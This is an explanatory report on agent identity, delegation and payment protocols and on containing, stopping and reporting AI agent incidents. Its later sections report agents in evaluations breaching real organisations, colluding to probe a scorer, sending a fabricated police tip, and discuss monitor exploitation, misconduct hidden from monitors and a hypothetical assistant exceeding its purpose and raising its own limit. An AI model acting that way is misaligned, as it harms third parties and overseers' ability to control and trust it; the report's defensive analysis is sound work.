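Evidence of trustworthiness goes in an optional part of the entry called the trust manifest. It can include a cryptographic identity, whose domain must match the one in the identifier, and links to documents such as a SOC 2 report (an auditor's report on a company's security controls). An assistant can ask a registry for only agents with a SOC 2 report. However, the filter matches what the publisher typed in the catalogue, so somebody still has to open the report and check whether it covers the agent.

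The publisher can sign the manifest too. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* points out that checking the signature is circular if anyone who can alter the catalogue can also alter the key used to verify it. A hacker who took over the supplier's web server could change the invoicing agent's address, post a new key and sign the altered version, and the signature would verify. The supplier can avoid this by keeping the key on a system that the web server's administrators can't change.

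Once the assistant has found an agent, ARD leaves login and permission to the protocol named in the entry. ARD is still a draft, and its version labels are slightly confusing. Bu and colleagues' text is dated 28 May 2026 and marked v0.5, but API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes a v0.9 draft with the same date, so a contract that requires ARD should attach the text.

### Delegation through OAuth

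The OAuth exchange in MCP gives the client a token to access a server. When an agent acts for a user, the token should also identify the two separately. OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard that Courtney and colleagues rely on for a person's authorisation, allows a token to name both. The bank's log can then show "invoice assistant, acting for finance officer", whereas a password login would have shown only the officer's name.

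The difference matters when something goes wrong. Help Net Security warns that if an agent impersonates a customer and places a bad order, the order will appear in the logs as the customer's, and the business will probably absorb the cost. The warning comes in a report on a product launch by Descope, which sells sign-in software, but the point about the logs is hard to dispute.

Token exchange also lets an agent pass on less authority than it has. Suppose the invoice assistant has permission to pay up to €10,000 and needs another agent to convert €300 into dollars. The assistant can request a new token from the authorisation server that covers only the conversion. If it handed over its own token, the currency agent would have access to the whole €10,000. This works only if the authorisation server supports such a limit and the bank enforces it.

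*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines these steps into a profile, a set of choices about how to use an existing standard. The profile covers how to identify the particular agent, get the user's consent and narrow the agent's authority by token exchange. It also ties each token to one service and to a key the agent holds, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. The profile uses existing OAuth mechanisms wherever possible and adds no new types of server address.

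*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) instead proposes a new protocol with four modes of access, ranging from one based on the agent's identity to a federated one with four parties. Both documents are individual proposals to the IETF, not agreed standards.

#### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose technical guidance many American companies follow voluntarily, has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its inquiries about identity have so far leaned towards reusing existing standards. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked industry how to apply identity and authorisation standards to agents, Biometric Update reported. In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation separately asked for public input on the security of agent systems.

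Courtney and colleagues cite that second request, together with Article 50 of the EU AI Act, as evidence that regulators are moving towards mandatory, verifiable agent identity. This overstates the evidence, because a request for comments sets no requirements and Article 50 is mainly about telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or its output. A company can meet that duty by having its chatbot say that it is a chatbot, without proving which one it is or who runs it.

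NIST's starting point still seems right for most companies. A bank, for example, already has OAuth servers, staff who understand them and auditors who know what to check. The case for something new is stronger where agents create other agents or contact businesses that have no record of them, because older OAuth systems usually require a developer to register an application in advance. Newer OAuth mechanisms partly remove this difficulty, and the Personal Agent Protocol uses them.

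### The Personal Agent Protocol

Meta and Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, designed the Personal Agent Protocol (nicknamed Poppy) for agents that run errands for consumers. According to the protocol's website, a company must currently either block such an agent or let it sign in as the customer and do anything the customer can.

The protocol has developed quickly. According to posts on Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page, named after the company's co-founder, it was announced on 6 October 2026, followed by a public draft on 9 October and version 1.0 on 13 November. The October draft was version 0.1, and at least one more draft, version 0.4, came before version 1.0.

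Suppose a customer asks Muse, Meta's personal agent, to move a hotel booking by a day. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, sets out the visit under draft 0.1:

1. Muse fetches a file called `poppy.json` from the hotel's website. The file lists the ways to sign in and the routes that the hotel offers to agents.
2. Muse begins as a guest, which is enough to see which rooms are free.
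3. To reach the booking, the customer signs in through OAuth, either on the hotel's own page or with credentials already set up with the agent.
4. The customer chooses whether Muse gets read-only or write access.

The hotel then decides which route Muse takes. According to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, the route can be the hotel's ordinary web pages, an interface built on a standard such as MCP, or the hotel's own agent. The guest visit and the signed-in visit form one session, so Muse doesn't have to start again when it changes route.

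The sign-in identifies the customer, and the hotel also learns which agent is visiting. Muse gives the web address of a document that describes the agent, and the hotel reads it without having registered Muse beforehand. The address also gives some evidence of who operates Muse. The hotel then ties the session to a key that Muse holds.

Permission is the weakest part. Agents get either read or write access, so the access that lets Muse move the booking also lets it cancel the booking by mistake. In the website's example, a hotel requires the user's approval before an agent books a room. But PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) lists signed approvals, and payments tied to an approval, as still on the roadmap for 1.0. A hotel can therefore ask for approval, but the protocol doesn't yet give it a signed record that the guest agreed.

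Companies can set finer limits in their own systems. Walmart, one of Poppy's early partners, has begun to give each agent a separate profile in the customer's account. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* reports that customers can approve every purchase or set a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, and can switch the agent off at any time. These controls are close to what a careful customer would want, but they apply only to the customer's Walmart account and don't limit what the agent spends elsewhere.

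Businesses may not all be on the same version, either. Sierra announced that 1.0 was enabled for every merchant on Shopify, which provides online shops for other businesses. On 17 November, PyTorchKR found that the files of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury were all in version 0.4. The two versions are incompatible, so an agent that supports only 1.0 couldn't use any of the four files. A sample of four, taken four days after a release, is weak evidence about Shopify as a whole. But a developer can check a company's version in a minute by opening its `poppy.json`, which is worth doing before relying on the announcement.

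### Signed purchase mandates

Write access is too broad a permission for shopping, where the customer usually has a product and a price in mind. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to deal with this. According to its overview, payment systems assume that a human is buying directly through a trusted page. They have no secure way to confirm that an agent is genuine and has authority to buy, so it is unclear who is liable for a transaction.

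AP2 relies on mandates. A mandate is a statement of what somebody has authorised, in a form that software can read, with a digital signature. The signer makes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed and that the text hasn't changed since. The first version of AP2 had three kinds:

- An intent mandate sets out what the agent may buy while the user is away, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry time.
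- A cart mandate lists the exact goods and the price. The shop signs it, and the user also signs it if she is present.
- A payment mandate informs the card network and the bank that issued the card that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

OpenAI and Stripe published a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), in the same month. PayPal's *Making Sense of the AI Shopping Protocol Moment* (2026) describes ACP as optimised for merchants that connect to ChatGPT, and contrasts it with Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a companion to AP2 that aims to work across many platforms. ACP puts its limits in the payment token, which works only at one shop, up to a maximum amount and until a set time, so a thief can do little with it. The payment company issues this token. This is simpler than a chain of signed mandates, and probably enough for a purchase that the user confirms on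 screen. But a token for $120 at a shoe shop doesn't record what the user wanted, whereas AP2's intent mandate can.

### The wrong size for $118

Suppose a runner who wears size 8 tells her agent to buy running shoes for less than $120 within 24 hours. She signs an intent mandate with those terms and goes to work. Six hours later the agent buys a size 9 pair for $118, including tax and delivery.

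| Check | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runner's signature on the intent mandate | Her key signed exactly these terms | Valid |
| Time | The agent bought the shoes after six hours | Within 24 hours |
| Product | Running shoes | Matches |
| Price | $118 in total | Below $120 |
| Shop's signature on the cart | The shop offered this pair, in size 9, for $118 | Valid |
| Payment | The shop and the amount match the cart | Valid |

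The conditions the runner signed did not specify a size, so every signature verifies and every condition holds. The shop delivered what its cart described and the bank paid the right shop the right amount, so the software detects no error.

The records are enough to settle some disputes. The runner can't plausibly claim that a stranger placed the order, so a fraud dispute should fail. If the cart had specified size 8 and the parcel had contained size 9, the shop would clearly have been at fault. If the mandate had included "size 8", the mismatch with the cart would have been visible before payment, and the agent should have refused the purchase.

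The mandate currently gives the runner no ground for refusing the charge, because under its terms she authorised the purchase. She loses the $118 unless another rule lets her recover it, most likely the shop's returns policy. In the EU, consumers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days, although they may have to pay the postage. Otherwise she would need to rely on the card network's dispute rules or the agent's terms of service, and a signature doesn't change either of those.

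Her best claim may be against the agent's operator. Perhaps she mentioned her size in a conversation last month and the agent ignored it. That would ordinarily count as the agent's mistake, but the conversation is her main evidence, she didn't sign it, and the operator holds the only full copy. If the operator can delete it before she complains, she may have no case.

If she had been present to sign the final cart, the screen would have shown "size 9". She could have caught the error, but her complaint would have been weaker if she had missed it. She would also have lost some of the convenience of sending an agent.

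Other payment systems have not yet written their rules on this. In October 2026 several European payment schemes, including Poland's BLIK and Belgium's Bancontact, formed a council with the payments company PPRO to develop standards for purchases by agents. According to The Paypers, one of the council's five areas of work covers consent and mandates, and another covers disputes, refunds and liability. The council would benefit from working on these two areas together, because what a mandate must contain largely determines which disputes it can resolve.

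For shoes, a standard could require the agent to list every detail it would otherwise choose itself and to ask the user about each one before she signs. The runner would have had to answer one question, about her size. A weekly grocery order would produce a longer, more tedious list, so the standard's drafters would have to decide which products need one. Clothing shops would be a good place to start.

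## Containing agents, stopping them and reporting failures

Tokens and mandates restrain an agent only at the systems that check them. A bank can refuse a payment above the agreed limit, but it can't keep the same agent out of the payroll system or another organisation's server. A company needs containment for that, and a way to stop the agent if containment fails. Both became urgent in the summer of 2026, when it emerged that agents under test had reached the systems of real organisations.

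### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, and it moved to contain them.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, in which a developer tests how well a model can solve hacking problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

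The SC Media commentary *Defend AI together, or fail alone* instead describes a single agent that took 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That is longer than the attack, so the two accounts probably cover different periods of activity. The commentary also says the agent was looking for answers to its test problems, whereas METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

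On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026), *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The models reached systems including a production database, and one model created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic's evaluation partner, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

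The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reported in early August that the institute had seen models from OpenAI and Anthropic engage in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" aimed at real people and organisations. The 8% rate depends heavily on the tasks and safeguards the testers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often an invoice assistant would take unauthorised actions.

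There is no agreed total of AI agent incidents. An executive at the security company Mitiga wrote in TechRadar that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He counts over 80 himself. His company has something to gain from a high number, but the larger problem is that companies had no common definition of an incident when most of these events took place.

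### What counts as a control incident

The US agencies NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published a definition on 16 October 2026, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence", or SI, here means AI and doesn't imply that the agents are cleverer than people. A recent executive order directs agencies to use the term for AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

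A control incident involves "significant uninstructed actions" that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The limits that the agent breaches can be explicit or implicit, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An agent's unprompted message to the police can therefore count as a control incident even if the operator never wrote "do not contact the police".

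An ordinary cybersecurity incident is an attack on a computer system, whereas a control incident is trouble caused by the AI system itself, whether or not it attacks anything. The guidance gives examples that include moving physical machinery without authority, contacting outside parties and making unauthorised financial transactions. It also defines a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

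The word "uninstructed" causes most of the difficulty, as the Anthropic case shows. If an operator tells a model to attack the targets in a simulation, and a target turns out to be a real company, one could argue that the operator instructed the attack. One could also argue that the instruction covered only simulated targets, so the model exceeded it as soon as it touched a real one. The guidance's examples include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, so a misconfigured test doesn't by itself excuse the agent, though this example probably doesn't settle whether the attack was instructed.

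The definition excludes prompt injection, which suits a researcher studying whether agents depart from their tasks of their own accord. The exclusion is less useful to a company that finds money missing, because the company may not know at first whether its assistant misread an invoice, obeyed a fraudster or raised its own limit, and it might need weeks with the logs to find out. A contract that borrows the definition should therefore require notice of any unauthorised action with serious effects, and leave the classification for later.

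### The ten practices

The agencies divide the practices into five stages, from preparation to reporting. National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describe them as follows.

| Stage | Practice | Some of the recommended measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Give the agent only the access its task needs; route network traffic through a monitored gateway; build ways to block or end its activity quickly |
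| Prepare | 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready | Hold drills; score severity; open a channel for outside reports; start a run only when senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Define each agent's boundary; watch the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Keep agents away from monitoring systems and logs; attack the monitors in tests |
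| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Save model weights, environments, tool calls and rejected actions as far as the investigation needs them |
| Respond | 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity | Stop affected agents automatically; pause similar ones; revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Rebuild from verified copies; check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
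| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Notify every party whose systems the agent compromised, including those that were not its final target |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Meet legal duties; volunteer details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The first practice assumes that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. An operator that accepts this can't rely on a single barrier, however good it looks. It has to assume the barrier will eventually fail and work out what the agent could reach next.

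The same assumption applies to monitoring. Companies often use one AI model to watch another, and the guidance warns that the watched model's output may contain material designed to exploit the monitor. It also recommends that people verify the key facts after an incident, with cross-checks by models from a different family. Two models from the same family may share a blind spot, which would make their agreement weak evidence.

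Restarting after an incident during training poses an unusual problem, because training changes a model according to how well its outputs score. A careless recovery could reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident. It could also penalise only the behaviour that the monitors caught, producing a model whose misconduct is harder to detect. The guidance asks operators to design recovery procedures that avoid both outcomes, but this is difficult because operators can't easily tell whether a model has stopped misbehaving or now does so undetected.

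The guidance suggests doing the restart check by replaying the recorded steps of the incident against the strengthened controls. This is a good test of whether the controls would catch the same steps, but it can't establish that the containment is sound, because the agent may take another route next time. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 pointed out that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

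### Deployers and victims

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA singled out agents that aren't yet on the market and have "reduced safeguards", The Vanguard USA reports. The practices "may also apply to deployers", but they aren't written for companies like a furniture maker that uses an invoice assistant. Such a company can limit access, keep logs and revoke credentials, but it usually can't preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) because the developer holds them.

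Five months before this document, on 1 May, CISA (2026) and the NSA released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. National Law Review overlooks that guidance when it calls the later document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents. The May guidance is the better starting point for an ordinary deployer.

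The TechRadar article criticises the October guidance for neglecting victims. The victims it lists include Hugging Face, the Medicare portal of Services Australia and some US State Department forms, and none of the organisations affected was training or evaluating an advanced agent at the time. The article is right that the guidance isn't addressed to them, but the criticism goes a little far, since under the eighth practice developers should notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. The guidance doesn't advise victims on how to recognise a stray agent in their own systems or whom to call about it.

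The article makes a better point about monitoring, which is that the layers the guidance names leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and access grants through which a deployed agent acts. The sixth practice calls for revoking credentials, but an operator can revoke only the ones it knows about. The invoice assistant's operator should therefore keep a list of every token the assistant holds and monitor how each one is used.

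NIST plans to fill some of these gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency will update SP 800-61, its main guide to handling security incidents, and is considering two parts. One would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and the other might cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that cause harm. The second part would be more useful to the furniture maker, because an assistant can pay the wrong supplier without a security breach.

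### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Companies usually investigate their own incidents and keep the results to themselves, so other deployers, who may be using the same model with the same tools, cannot learn from them. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations that includes Nvidia, has drafted a proposal to pool this information, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced a request for comments on 4 August.

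Members would report incidents and near-misses in confidence and promptly notify any organisation affected. The aim is to learn from these reports, not to assign blame or enforce rules. Reviewers would examine the whole system, including its safeguards, tools, monitoring and people, and turn recurring failures into advice for everyone. SAFE might also publish tests and detection rules that other companies could run.

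According to Cybersecurity Dive, the proposal would give members 72 hours to tell customers about a "credible" exposure of data and four business days to report an incident to the exchange. Members would also have to publish a preliminary report within 30 days, with a qualification about security. The publication requirement suggests that what a company tells the exchange would stay confidential, but not the fact that an incident occurred.

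These limits are far shorter than some recent delays. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. A reporting deadline would not have shortened the second delay if it ran from when the company discovered the problem. It might even reward companies for weak monitoring. SAFE would also have to set some expectation for monitoring, or at least ask members to report how long each incident went unnoticed.

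Reports of near-misses may be the most valuable part of the scheme. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that an incident in which an agent probes a boundary and fails "never gets published", although other companies with similar systems need that information. A company has little reason to disclose a near-miss publicly, since doing so would embarrass it over an event that harmed nobody. Confidential reporting avoids much of that embarrassment, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a member that reports no near-misses is careful or just isn't reporting them.

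Reports are useful only if readers can compare them. SC Media calls for a common way to describe what the agent was doing, which safeguards failed and what happened next. It also advises companies to save the outside material an agent read, such as a web page with hidden instructions, because the page may change before an investigator sees it. For the invoice assistant, the company would keep the original email and its attachment, not just the text the model extracted.

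The draft also promises independent governance, with no single vendor able to control the findings. Reviewers need that independence because they will sometimes have to conclude that a member's product was at fault. Before joining, a company should ask who appoints the reviewers, who pays them and whether a member can delay a finding about itself.

SAFE doesn't replace reporting to the authorities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates continuing knowledge sharing among developers, researchers and governments from formal reports to a designated government body. Most of SAFE is knowledge sharing. Some companies may soon have to make more formal reports under US law, since a Senate bill would require big suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

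In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. SAFE's deadlines were therefore proposals, so a contract that refers to "SAFE reporting" should spell out the terms.

### What a stopping requirement has to define

The October guidance recommends mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. Two companies could both claim to have these and mean very different things. Customers could compare the companies' ability to stop an agent only if a standard defined what counts as an order to stop, when timing starts, what access the company cuts off and what evidence shows that the stop worked. Scientists also addressed standards for containment in a letter of 13 October, three days before the guidance appeared, and the Accord has a clause on unintended access.

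#### The order to stop

Someone must have the authority to stop the agent at any hour without calling a meeting first. In the invoice case, this might be a duty officer in finance or IT, and a standard should require the company to name that officer and a deputy. The standard should also protect them from punishment for false alarms, since an officer who expects a reprimand for halting payments will wait for more evidence.

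Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures could unfold faster than people can respond, MeriTalk reported. The October guidance accordingly calls for automatic shutdown of affected agents. It also asks for policies on shutting agents down when monitors fail or someone tampers with them, because an operator that can't see what an agent is doing has no basis for letting it continue.

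It is harder to give outsiders a way to stop an agent. Hugging Face could close its own systems to OpenAI's agents, but it couldn't switch the agents off. Letting any outsider stop an agent would invite abuse. A reasonable compromise is to give outsiders a contact who can order a stop and must respond within a set time.

#### The clock

OpenAI has stated a stopping time of 35 seconds. The figure excludes detection time, so it can't be compared with a figure from a company that starts its clock earlier. Suppose that the invoice assistant gives itself a higher spending limit one morning:

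| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The assistant makes its first unauthorised payment |
| 09:40:00 | The monitoring software raises an alarm |
| 09:52:00 | The duty officer orders a stop |
| 09:52:35 | The host software stops running the model |
| 10:10:00 | The bank revokes the assistant's token |

The company could truthfully report a stopping time of 35 seconds, measured from the officer's order to the end of the model's activity. Measured from the alarm, the time is 12 minutes and 35 seconds. From the first payment it is more than 52 minutes, and if the stop isn't complete until the token stops working, it is 70 minutes. A rival that reported ten minutes on the last measure would have a much better system, but a buyer who saw only "35 seconds" and "ten minutes" would pick the wrong one.

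Detecting a problem sooner usually matters more than saving the final half-minute it takes to stop an agent. SC Media counted 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face case, an average of one every 22 seconds. At that rate, an agent takes one or two actions in 35 seconds and about 160 in an hour. OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers a week after the attack had ended, a delay that a better off switch would not have shortened.

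#### Tools and credentials

Stopping the model doesn't stop everything it started. The bank's token may remain valid until it expires, and MCP only recommends that tokens be short-lived. The supplier's agent may still be working on an A2A task, another agent may hold a narrower token that the assistant passed on, and the bank may have payments queued for the afternoon. Participants in NIST's workshop said that isolating one machine may not be enough when an agent has access to several connected services, and ExecutiveGov reports that they wanted more work on containment based on an agent's permissions.

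One practical solution is to keep the bank's token in a gateway and never give it to the assistant. Closing the gateway then cuts the assistant off from the bank, the mail and the accounts at once. The company still has to deal with the queued payments, so a standard should require a list of the actions that continue after a stop, and should say who cancels or completes each one.

Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. If switching off the invoice assistant also means switching off the accounting system, the duty officer will hesitate. Separate credentials for each agent let the company stop one and leave the rest of the business running.

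#### Proof that the stop worked

The agent's own log is poor evidence, since an agent that has escaped its limits may also have affected its records. A TechRadar article recommends relying on the logs of the systems that receive the agent's requests and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. After a stop, a tester can use the agent's credentials to send a harmless request to each system on the list. Every system should refuse it, and each refusal leaves a timestamp that the agent didn't write.

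A clause for a contract or a control standard might read:

> The operator MUST stop the agent within 60 seconds of an automatic alarm or an order from a duty officer. The stop is complete when no system on the access list accepts a request from the agent. The operator MUST record the times of the first unauthorised action, its detection, the order and the completed stop.

The 60-second limit is an invented example, and a company whose agent controls machinery would need a shorter one. The clause doesn't set a limit for detection, because a company could appear to meet it by failing to notice its slowest cases. An auditor can instead test detection with an unannounced drill, staging an unauthorised payment to a dummy account and timing how long the company takes to notice after the payment leaves.

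## Finding what a specification leaves open

The stopping clause above deals with a harm that its drafters had already thought of. To find the harms a specification misses, a reader has to start with the harm and work back to the text. Write one sentence saying who does what to whom, then answer four questions:

1. **Which clause forbids it?** Only a MUST or MUST NOT counts, and only if it isn't inside an optional part.
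2. **Whom does the clause bind?** It should be someone who can prevent the harm. A duty on the bank's server is little use if only the host has the invoice.
3. **What measurement would show a breach?** The answer should name a record and the party that holds it.
4. **What follows from a breach?** The answer is usually in a contract or a statute.

Few specifications answer all four questions, and they don't need to. The reader is trying to find out which other document has to supply the missing answer and whether it exists.

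A specification is most likely to leave open what happens after something goes wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the shared systems that agents need into three functions: attributing actions to agents and people, shaping their interactions, and detecting and remedying harm. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour is still the less mature part.

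The table applies the questions to three invented cases involving MCP and A2A.

| Harm | Clause | Party bound | Measurement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant uses its access to mail to judge a supplier's finances, then delays payment | None, since its token is valid | None | Logs, if the company has written down the assistant's purpose | Only what the company's own rules provide |
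| Forty assistants delay paying the same supplier | None, since each pays on time | None | Payment data from all forty companies | None |
| A buyer loses money because an agent gave the wrong delivery date | None on whether a message is true | None | The message and the delivery record | A contract or a court decides |

### An agent that exceeds its purpose

Suppose the invoice assistant has permission to read the company's mail to find invoices. In one message, the sales director mentions that a packaging supplier is short of cash. To protect the company, the assistant starts paying that supplier on day 30, the last day the contract allows, instead of day 10 as before. Nobody asked it to assess suppliers' finances, but it had a valid token for the mail, and delaying a payment sends no message that a server could reject.

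The company could add a rule that the assistant MUST use the mail only to process invoices. That settles the first two questions but is hard to test, because the logs record which messages the assistant opened but not why. A better solution is to enforce the purpose through permissions, by giving the assistant a separate mailbox that receives only invoices. If the company can't do that, it can require an invoice number with every search and have an auditor check a sample of the searches. The assistant might attach a false number, so the sample has to include searches that look normal.

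Chan and colleagues also propose oversight layers, which use software to detect when an agent needs outside intervention and give someone a way to intervene. Such a layer could flag the change in payment dates. But they warn that people may ignore flags that are too frequent or too complicated. A clause that requires an oversight layer should therefore also limit how many flags one reviewer must handle in a day.

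### Conforming agents that cause damage together

Now suppose forty of the supplier's customers use assistants built on the same model, and each owes the supplier €8,400. A trade newspaper reports the supplier's cash problems, and all forty assistants move their payments from day 10 to day 30, which the customers' contracts allow. The supplier was expecting €336,000, can't pay its staff and closes.

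*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents fail. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between competitors in a market. The supplier's case is closest to conflict, because each assistant protects its own company's cash even though most of the customers would prefer the supplier to survive. The assistants' use of the same model makes the problem worse, because they are likely to react in the same way at the same time.

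Hammond and colleagues observed that developers test AI systems in isolation, although errors that are acceptable in one agent can compound across a network. A later review, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), makes the stronger claim that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures. This is probably too strong, since a tester who saw one assistant delay payment after bad news could guess what forty would do. But an MCP conformance test wouldn't cover payment dates.

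*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, cites work by Bisconti and colleagues on correlated failures that can arise even when each agent complies with its local rules. It also cites Idowu and colleagues on how hard it is to separate harmful collusion from useful cooperation. For example, a rule that stopped assistants from sharing information about suppliers would also stop them from warning one another about a fraudulent supplier.

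No single customer can measure this harm, so a duty on each customer wouldn't achieve much. The assistant's vendor is better placed to measure it. A control standard could require the vendor to run many copies of the assistant against a simulated supplier before release, and to watch for sudden changes across all its customers afterwards. Hammond and colleagues recommend such simulations, along with studies of how well they match real use. The vendor would still miss the effect of rival products, so competitors have good reason to agree on a shared test.

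### A loss that no party accepts

A buyer's agent orders a wardrobe from the furniture maker, whose sales agent promises delivery on Friday. The buyer pays a fitter €300 to come that day, but the wardrobe doesn't arrive until Tuesday. The maker blames a date from the packaging supplier's agent, and the supplier says the date was only an estimate. The operator of the buyer's agent points to terms of service that exclude such losses. As with the shoes in the wrong size, the records show what happened but not who should pay.

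The furniture maker is the natural starting point. An adviser writing in Observer says that when a bank's agent moves money without authority, the bank answers to its clients and regulators, even if it bought the model from someone else. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly held the airline liable for its website chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that case involved one company's chatbot and a human customer, so it doesn't settle how the maker, the supplier and the developers should divide a loss.

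Better identification of agents would only partly help. Chan and colleagues suggest that linking an agent to a person or company could provide evidence that it made a contract on their behalf. But they note that these tools don't resolve how to allocate liability, and that several parties may share responsibility, such as the employee who used the agent, the managers who reviewed its actions and their employer. Hammond and colleagues list liability for harms that no single AI system caused as a question for further research, and the later work cited in *Institutional AI* still treats attribution as an open challenge.

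Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's action. A rollback could cancel the wardrobe sale, but the fitter would still have lost his Friday. Rollbacks can also create moral hazard, because developers and users have less reason to supervise an agent if somebody else bears the cost of undoing its mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance premiums or deductibles to deal with this.

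A contract among the companies could settle the buyer's position more directly:

> The seller MUST compensate a consumer for a loss caused by a false statement from the seller's agent. The seller MAY then recover the cost from another party to this agreement.

The buyer would then have one company to complain to, and the companies could argue about the rest among themselves. Sellers would probably insist on a maximum amount, which is reasonable as long as they tell the buyer before she orders.

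### Why negotiators leave matters open

Some gaps are oversights, but negotiators leave others on purpose. They do this for four common reasons, and each calls for a different response from the reader.

#### The messages don't show the behaviour

MCP leaves consent to the host because the messages don't show whether anyone gave it. Harm further along a chain of agents is similarly hard to observe. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes infectious code or prompts to a second agent. The first agent's deployer monitors its own system and doesn't see the damage to the other one.

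The drafter's best response is to give the duty to someone who can see the harm. Chan and colleagues propose that people and agents affected by an agent's actions should be able to report incidents, with filters to prevent large numbers of spurious reports. The second agent's deployer could then warn the first agent's deployer.

#### No agreed measurement exists

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote, "I'd like an industry standard that specifies a first limit on development," as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) adds that his essay calls for common standards of evaluation and transparency. OpenAI had signed the Accord less than two months earlier, so his request suggests that the Accord contains no usable threshold.

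Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

> log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on average (strictly, the geometric mean), and 0.76 means about 47%.

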